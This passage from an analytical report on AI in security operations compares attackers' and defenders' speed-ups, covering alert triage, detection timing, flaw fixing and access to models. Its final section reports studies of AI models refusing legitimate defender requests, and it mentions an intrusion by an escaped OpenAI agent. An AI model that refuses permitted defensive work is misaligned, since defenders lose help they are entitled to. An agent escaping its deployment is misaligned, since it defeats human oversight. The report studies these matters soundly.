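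Amazon's test cases are more varied. Begimher and colleagues' agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents, or 2.9 percent, and dismissed 73.4 percent of the 319 false alarms. The researchers estimate that experienced analysts catch 85 to 90 percent of real incidents and dismiss 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. This suggests the agent misses far fewer attacks than people do, but the analysts' figures come from everyday operations, not from the same cases. Analysts may also never learn of some attacks they missed, which would make their true detection rate lower than the estimate.

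The agent did worst on false alarms about malicious files, dismissing only 48 percent of them. The researchers attribute this to the logs, which recorded little of what happened inside the machines.

Applying the measured rates to the invented rule shows how much depends on dismissing harmless alerts.

| Triage | Real alerts missed | Harmless alerts dismissed | Alerts left per day | Share that are real |
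|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 1,010 | 1% |
| Invented AI | 5% | 99% | 19 | 48% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 98.8% | 21 | 45% |
| Amazon's agent | 2.9% | 73.4% | 276 | 3% |

AIDA and Amazon's agent miss almost the same share of attacks, but Amazon's leaves 13 times as many alerts. The table doesn't show which is better, because the two were given different alerts. It does show that an agent can match people on both measures and still leave them too many alerts to handle from a noisy behavioral rule.

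Cisco used an AI triage system for a week at its Cisco Live EMEA 2026 conference. According to a daily.dev summary of Cisco's report, the system examined 179 incidents, dismissed 176 as false positives and passed on three real threats, reducing a week of analysts' work to reviewing three reports.

The summary calls the 176 dismissals correct but doesn't say whether anyone checked them independently. If one of them had been a real attack, analysts relying on the system would still have seen three reports and might never have learned of it. Three detected threats are also too few to estimate how often the system misses an attack. A system that misses 30 percent of attacks would catch three out of three about a third of the time.

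The Cisco deployment therefore shows that AI can greatly reduce the number of incidents people have to read, but not that it does so safely. The two benchmarks measured missed attacks, but only on replayed or simulated activity. None of the three evaluations had analysts work through the same alerts with and without AI, which would be the best way to measure what AI adds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls for benchmarks that better represent real operations.

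AI that triages alerts well may still need detection rules. The GraphRAG study cites a 2026 benchmark in which models searched Windows logs for signs of 106 attack procedures, and the best model found 3.8 percent of the malicious events on average. Judging an alert is much easier than finding the attack, because a rule has already flagged where the agent should look.

### Responding

Once an alert seems real, defenders may isolate a machine, disable an account or end a session. Software can do any of these within seconds, but mistakes can do harm. In the invented example, isolating every machine that AI flags would stop about nine attacks and interrupt legitimate work about ten times a day. An organization might accept that if the interruption only meant signing in again, but probably not if it shut down a production server. In Cisco's system, people made the final judgment.

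AI can also speed up the response by working out how far an attack has spread. Amazon's agent found an average of 5.67 important facts per case that were not in the original alert. Such facts can include which other accounts an intruder reached with stolen credentials. But in real attacks, the agent found only 42 percent of the additional facts that experts had listed. A responder who relied on its report alone might disable one stolen account and leave the intruder in control of another.

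## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

If AI drafts a rule in an hour but the rule then waits two weeks for approval, the attacker still has two weeks. The outcome depends on how the total detection time, including delays, compares with the attacker's retooling time.

### A simple model of the race

Let r be the retooling time and d the detection time. An attacker starts using a new method, which works unnoticed for d days. Defenders then block it, and the attacker spends r days building a replacement. Each cycle lasts r + d days, so:

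blocked share = r / (r + d)

The figures below are invented. In the third row, approval and rollout take ten of the original 30 days of detection time. AI removes almost all the other work but does not shorten approval or rollout.

| Situation | r | d | Blocked share | Blocked share if the attacker prepares ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 days | 30 days | 67% | 50% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 6 days | 3 days | 67% | 50% |
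| Approval still takes ten days | 3 days | 10 days | 23% | 0% |

As before, equal speed-ups change nothing. The third row shows how the reply to the flattening argument can fail. A behavioral detection there blocks the attacker only 23 percent of the time, even though a new technique still takes the attacker 72 times as long as a new domain. Blocking domains works almost as well. If an attacker can replace a domain in an hour and a blocklist needs four hours to add it, defenders block the attacker 20 percent of the time.

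In the last column, the attacker starts on the next method the day the current one goes into use, instead of waiting to be caught. The attacker is then blocked only for the part of r that exceeds d, and always has a working method if retooling is faster than detection.

The blocked share also leaves out how much an attacker gets done while unblocked. In an intrusion that Palo Alto Networks described in September, an attacker using AI took under ten hours to do what the company thought would take people about two weeks. With d at 30 days, an attacker who needs two weeks can finish two intrusions in each 90-day cycle. If r and d are both ten times shorter and each intrusion takes ten hours, the attacker can finish seven in each nine-day cycle, or 70 in 90 days, although the blocked share is still 67 percent. If intrusions still took two weeks, a three-day detection time would stop every one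 before it was finished. Defenders therefore have to shorten detection time to keep pace with faster intrusions as well as faster retooling.

### Bianco's attacker's dilemma

A defender has to spot only one sign of an intruder to start a response. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) made this point in answer to the common claim among security people that an attacker has to find only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. Bianco (2022), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, called this the Attacker's Dilemma. Even after getting in, the attacker has to escape detection at every later stage of the attack.

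Bianco returned to the idea in two 2026 essays, the first on what AI agents do to the dilemma and the second on how defenders should respond. He argues that defenders benefit because agents tend to fall for decoys and because exposure can't be undone, so one team's discovery can protect everyone. Agents also behave more predictably than people. An attacker's time and infrastructure remain scarce even when individual attempts cost almost nothing, so Bianco advises against defenses that merely make each attempt slightly more expensive.

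His list of things that favor attackers is longer. Attackers can tolerate far more failure than defenders, whose AI can overwhelm analysts with false positives or let attacks through if it is wrong just 5 percent of the time. They can set up an AI-enabled attack in an afternoon or a few days for hundreds of dollars at most, while a company needs months to more than a year and at least six figures to set up an AI-enabled defense. They face no privacy rules, liability reviews or compliance checks, and their software has to work only once. Their agents can also explore a network so thoroughly that defenders lose much of the advantage of knowing it better.

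Bianco expects attackers to lead in the short and medium term because they will adopt AI faster, and the two sides to be more evenly matched in the long term. He adds that the gap may widen before it narrows. He puts no dates on these periods and gives no source for the deployment times and costs, so the forecast is an experienced practitioner's judgment.

### Exposure and sharing

Exposing an attacker's techniques or tools hurts the attacker only if defenders act on the information. Every technique in ATT&CK is public, yet the AI-assisted attackers that Guru and colleagues studied still relied on them. Tools fit Bianco's description better because a signature keeps matching the same tool for as long as anyone runs it. But the attacker loses only the cost of a replacement. In the earlier invented example, AI cut that cost from $21,000 to $1,400, which is too small a loss to be much of a deterrent.

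Sharing can make up for this, because every defender learns of an attack as soon as the first one detects it. Suppose an attacker uses one tool against 100 organizations, and each has a 5 percent chance per day of noticing it. An organization on its own needs 20 days on average. If all 100 share what they find immediately, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one notices the tool on the first day and warns the rest. Ten organizations sharing among themselves would need about two and a half days on average.

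If AI gives every victim a different tool, a shared file hash protects nobody else, and each organization is back to 20 days. Defenders then have to share what the tools have in common, such as the service they all contact or the order in which they act. This can work just as well as sharing a hash, but it is slower. A hash works on any network as soon as it arrives, while a behavioral rule needs the right logs, and each recipient has to find out which of its own administrators and programs set it off.

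That shift is far from complete. Unit 42 investigated a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organizations as the same file, and customers of the same phishing kit use the same techniques. An attacker who writes a new tool for each victim also has to test each one, and loses the efficiency of mass production. How often attackers do this is unknown.

Some of what defenders need to share also has no agreed name. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entries yet for an agent that runs a whole attack or decides by itself where to go next. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE and already shares indicators and TTPs with partners in government and industry.

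### Failure and response time

The claim that attackers can tolerate failure seems to conflict with the claim that exposure is irreversible. The formal model in Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) helps reconcile them by describing a breach as an "OR of ANDs". Any one path into the network is enough (the OR), but every step along that path has to succeed (the AND). The older saying about defenders covers only the OR, and Bianco's dilemma covers only the AND.

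Easy retries favor the attacker only while defenders let it keep trying after it fails. Suppose an attack path has five steps and an AI agent has a 50 percent chance of completing each one. A single attempt succeeds 3 percent of the time. With 100 independent attempts, the agent has a 96 percent chance of getting through at least once, but if defenders shut it out after five, its chance is 15 percent.

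An attacker who tries 1,000 organizations with a 5 percent success rate breaks into 50 of them. The attacker loses almost nothing from the 950 failures if each organization deals with its own attack and tells nobody. If the first ten organizations report what they saw and the rest can use it in time, most of the 50 may avoid a breach. Attackers can therefore tolerate failure partly because defenders share information slowly, which defenders can change.

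Bianco also warns that the time for acting on an alert is shrinking from days or hours to minutes. Suppose an intrusion has ten steps and defenders have a 10 percent chance of noticing each, which gives them a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one. If the steps are spread over ten days, almost any alert comes early enough. If all ten take 100 minutes and defenders need an hour to respond, only an alert in the first four steps leaves enough time, and the chance of stopping the intrusion falls to 34 percent even though the detection rules are just as good.

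AI agents can realistically take just minutes to get through a small target, such as Tracebit's test account, or to complete a single stage of an attack, but they have typically needed hours to get through a whole network.

Bianco recommends detecting attacks in close to real time, having AI agents investigate at least the less serious incidents, and using responses that managers have approved in advance. People would supervise the system and overrule it when necessary instead of approving every action. For attacks that are still too fast, he suggests dividing networks into small segments and giving each account as little access as possible, so that an intruder cannot get far before someone reacts. These last two measures also work against human attackers and do not depend on defenders acting faster than the attacker.

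### Approval and rollout

Bianco's comparison of an afternoon with a year is about setting up an AI system, which a company has to do only once. After that, it may be able to write and test new detections as fast as an attacker can write new tools, so this part of the attackers' lead should shrink by itself, as he expects. But every new detection has to go through approval and rollout, which set a minimum for d that better models do not lower.

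Nobody seems to have measured that floor for detection rules, but good figures exist for a related task, fixing software flaws. A fix closes a way in, whereas a detection rule recognizes someone who is trying to get in or has succeeded. Both have to be checked, approved and delivered before they help.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws before attackers do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious in those projects, and 91 percent were real. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two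 weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, criticizes Anthropic for withholding details and finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed. So few had been fixed partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many had only just heard about theirs. But Anthropic accepts that progress is now limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and fix flaws.

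Defenders move faster when they control the software themselves. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's own code, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model. In a single release, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Buntz (2026) reports in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* that Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 31 a year earlier. Only three of Mythos Preview's discoveries were serious enough to get their own entry in the public register of flaws, so the rise in fixes exaggerates the gain in safety, but it still shows how many flaws a well-organized team can fix when it doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

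Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can eventually remove software flaws for good if AI makes every flaw cheap to find. Attackers would then no longer gain an advantage, as they once could, by spending months of expensive work on one flaw that no automated tool would find. The argument is plausible for flaws in a program because their number is finite. It does not apply to detecting intrusions, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need a flaw at all.

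Firefox also provides the clearest measurement of how much a delay helps attackers. Developers often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and attackers can study it to learn about the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), could exploit this delay. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that these were all the releases from September 17 to October 26, and that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, without success.

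Other models can also turn published fixes into working attacks. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview built eight from 18 recent Firefox fixes and another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. A week's delay between publishing a fix and delivering it used to be fairly safe because few people could do this work. The same delay now gives an attacker several times as long as the work takes.

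Defenders can shorten such delays without new technology. In the third row of the model, cutting approval and rollout from ten days to one would raise the blocked share from 23 to 75 percent, which is more than defenders had before AI. But more mistakes would get through, because review catches some of them. A rule that only raises alerts can go live almost at once, because the worst it can do is waste analysts' time. A rule that locks people out needs more care, at least until it has run for a while without locking out the wrong people.

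### Watching everything

Defenders have to pay for AI every day, while attackers pay for it only during an attack. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told IT Brew that an attacker only has to find a way in, while a defender has to search a massive amount of data for anything unusual and pass it on to people, which uses a lot of tokens. An organization's budget limits how much of this it can do. For now, he expects defenders to be catching up with what attackers already do with AI.

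The difference can be large. The invented organization from the previous section records a million events a day. If each event takes up 200 tokens, having Claude Fable 5.2 read every event once would cost $1,600 a day, or $584,000 a year, at $8 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol would cost a quarter of that. A company with a thousand times as many events would pay $1.6 million a day for Claude Fable 5.2. By comparison, the median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK's test network cost $168.

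Reading each event once would also not be very useful, because detecting an attack usually requires looking at several events together. Starting with detection rules is cheaper. If conventional software applies the rules and passes on 1,010 alerts a day, a model can read 50,000 tokens of surrounding logs for each alert at a total cost of about $400. The model then reads 250 times as much text per alert as it would have per event, for a quarter of the price. As long as starting with rules is cheaper, defenders still have to decide what the rules should look for, and the pyramid is still relevant to that decision. Falling prices will let defenders use models to read more, but attackers benefit from the same prices.

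A large company can employ engineers to write rules for its own network, but more people may have to approve each rule. A small company usually buys its detection from a security vendor, which can send a new rule to all its customers at once. For hashes and domains, a small company may therefore be protected as quickly as a large one. It is worse off with behavioral rules, because it may have nobody to decide whether an overnight alert came from an intruder or a contractor.

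Small organizations also used to benefit from not being worth a skilled attacker's time. Bianco expects AI to bring attacks to targets that sophisticated hackers previously ignored. Whether AI speeds up attackers more than defenders hardly matters to a small organization that has no detection program to speed up. Automatic responses approved in advance could help it more than better rules, since nobody would have to be awake to respond.

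The volume of work is rising for everyone. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". He cites reports that incident responders were strained, but sees this as partly a good sign because it means people are fixing things. The same responders would also have to investigate new attacks and help write detections for them.

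### Who gets the best models

Defenders also need models roughly as good as attackers' to gain the same speed-up. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic is trying to give defenders better models, at least for a while. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, chosen mainly because a successful attack on their software could affect very large numbers of people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. It expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to 12 months.

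The Chinese company Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, released in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic's vetted partners had a better model, Mythos 5. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai's figures show GLM-5.3 completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completing 247. Only defenders with access to Mythos 5 kept their lead.

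*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, Epoch AI, October 16, 2026) bases its estimate on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the underlying scores.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
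| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The six-to-seven-month gap appears to be counted back from October to March and April. It is only four or five months if counted back from GLM-5.3's release.

This matters when comparing Epoch AI's estimate with an earlier one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared release dates and found a gap of four to seven months for models up to GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, likewise found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cybersecurity ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI's higher number is therefore not evidence that the gap has started to widen.

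AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but it is short for the work they have to do. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public take up about half of a six-month gap, and users then still have to install the update. It is also unclear how much the gap helps with detection. Anthropic's published results from Glasswing mostly cover flaws found and fixed. The main exception is a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and a single case is weak evidence about detection time.

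Reserving the strongest models for defenders can still help them, even though open-weight models reach any particular level of ability within a few months, because attackers who depend on open-weight models have weaker ones at any given moment. Uren (2026) went further in June, arguing that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot because nobody could reserve such abilities for defenders any longer. Attackers can also misuse closed models that are on general sale, as the 832 accounts banned by Anthropic show. Against those attackers, defenders have a lead only through the models that companies restrict.

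### Safeguards that block defenders

Restrictions meant to stop attackers also slow defenders down, because the two often ask for the same things. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests to AI models from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests.

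| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |

The models were 2.7 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying that the work was authorized also made refusals more likely. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

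Even a moderate refusal rate can cancel much of the time AI saves. Suppose a model cuts a malware analysis from ten hours to one, but refuses 34.3 percent of the time, and the analyst then does the work by hand. The average analysis takes 4.1 hours, so the speed-up is 2.4-fold instead of tenfold. An attacker whose model never refuses gets the full tenfold speed-up. The study is from March 2026, and newer models may refuse more or less often. Defenders may also get an answer by rewording a request or trying another model, which takes minutes instead of hours.

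After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, the company wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the escaped OpenAI agent had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the commercial models' safeguards blocked. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Hugging Face lost some time to the refusals, but it switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days.

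*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that most organizations could not have switched as easily as Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting open-weight models. It advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready before an incident. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders urged the US government in June to reverse a ban on Claude Fable 5. Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that when Fable 5 came out, its safeguards sent so many security questions to an older model that some practitioners found Fable 5 useless for their work. Anthropic's verification program helps, but applying during an incident is too late.

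Bianco writes that attackers do not face this penalty. They avoid the refusals, but those who do so by running an open-weight model are using one several months behind the best. A verified defender can use the newest model with few refusals. An unverified defender can at least match the attacker by using the same open-weight model, if the team has the hardware and skill to run it. Company policy may still prevent this, because the leading open-weight models for this work are Chinese, and a security team may have to show that a model is trustworthy before using it on evidence of a break-in.
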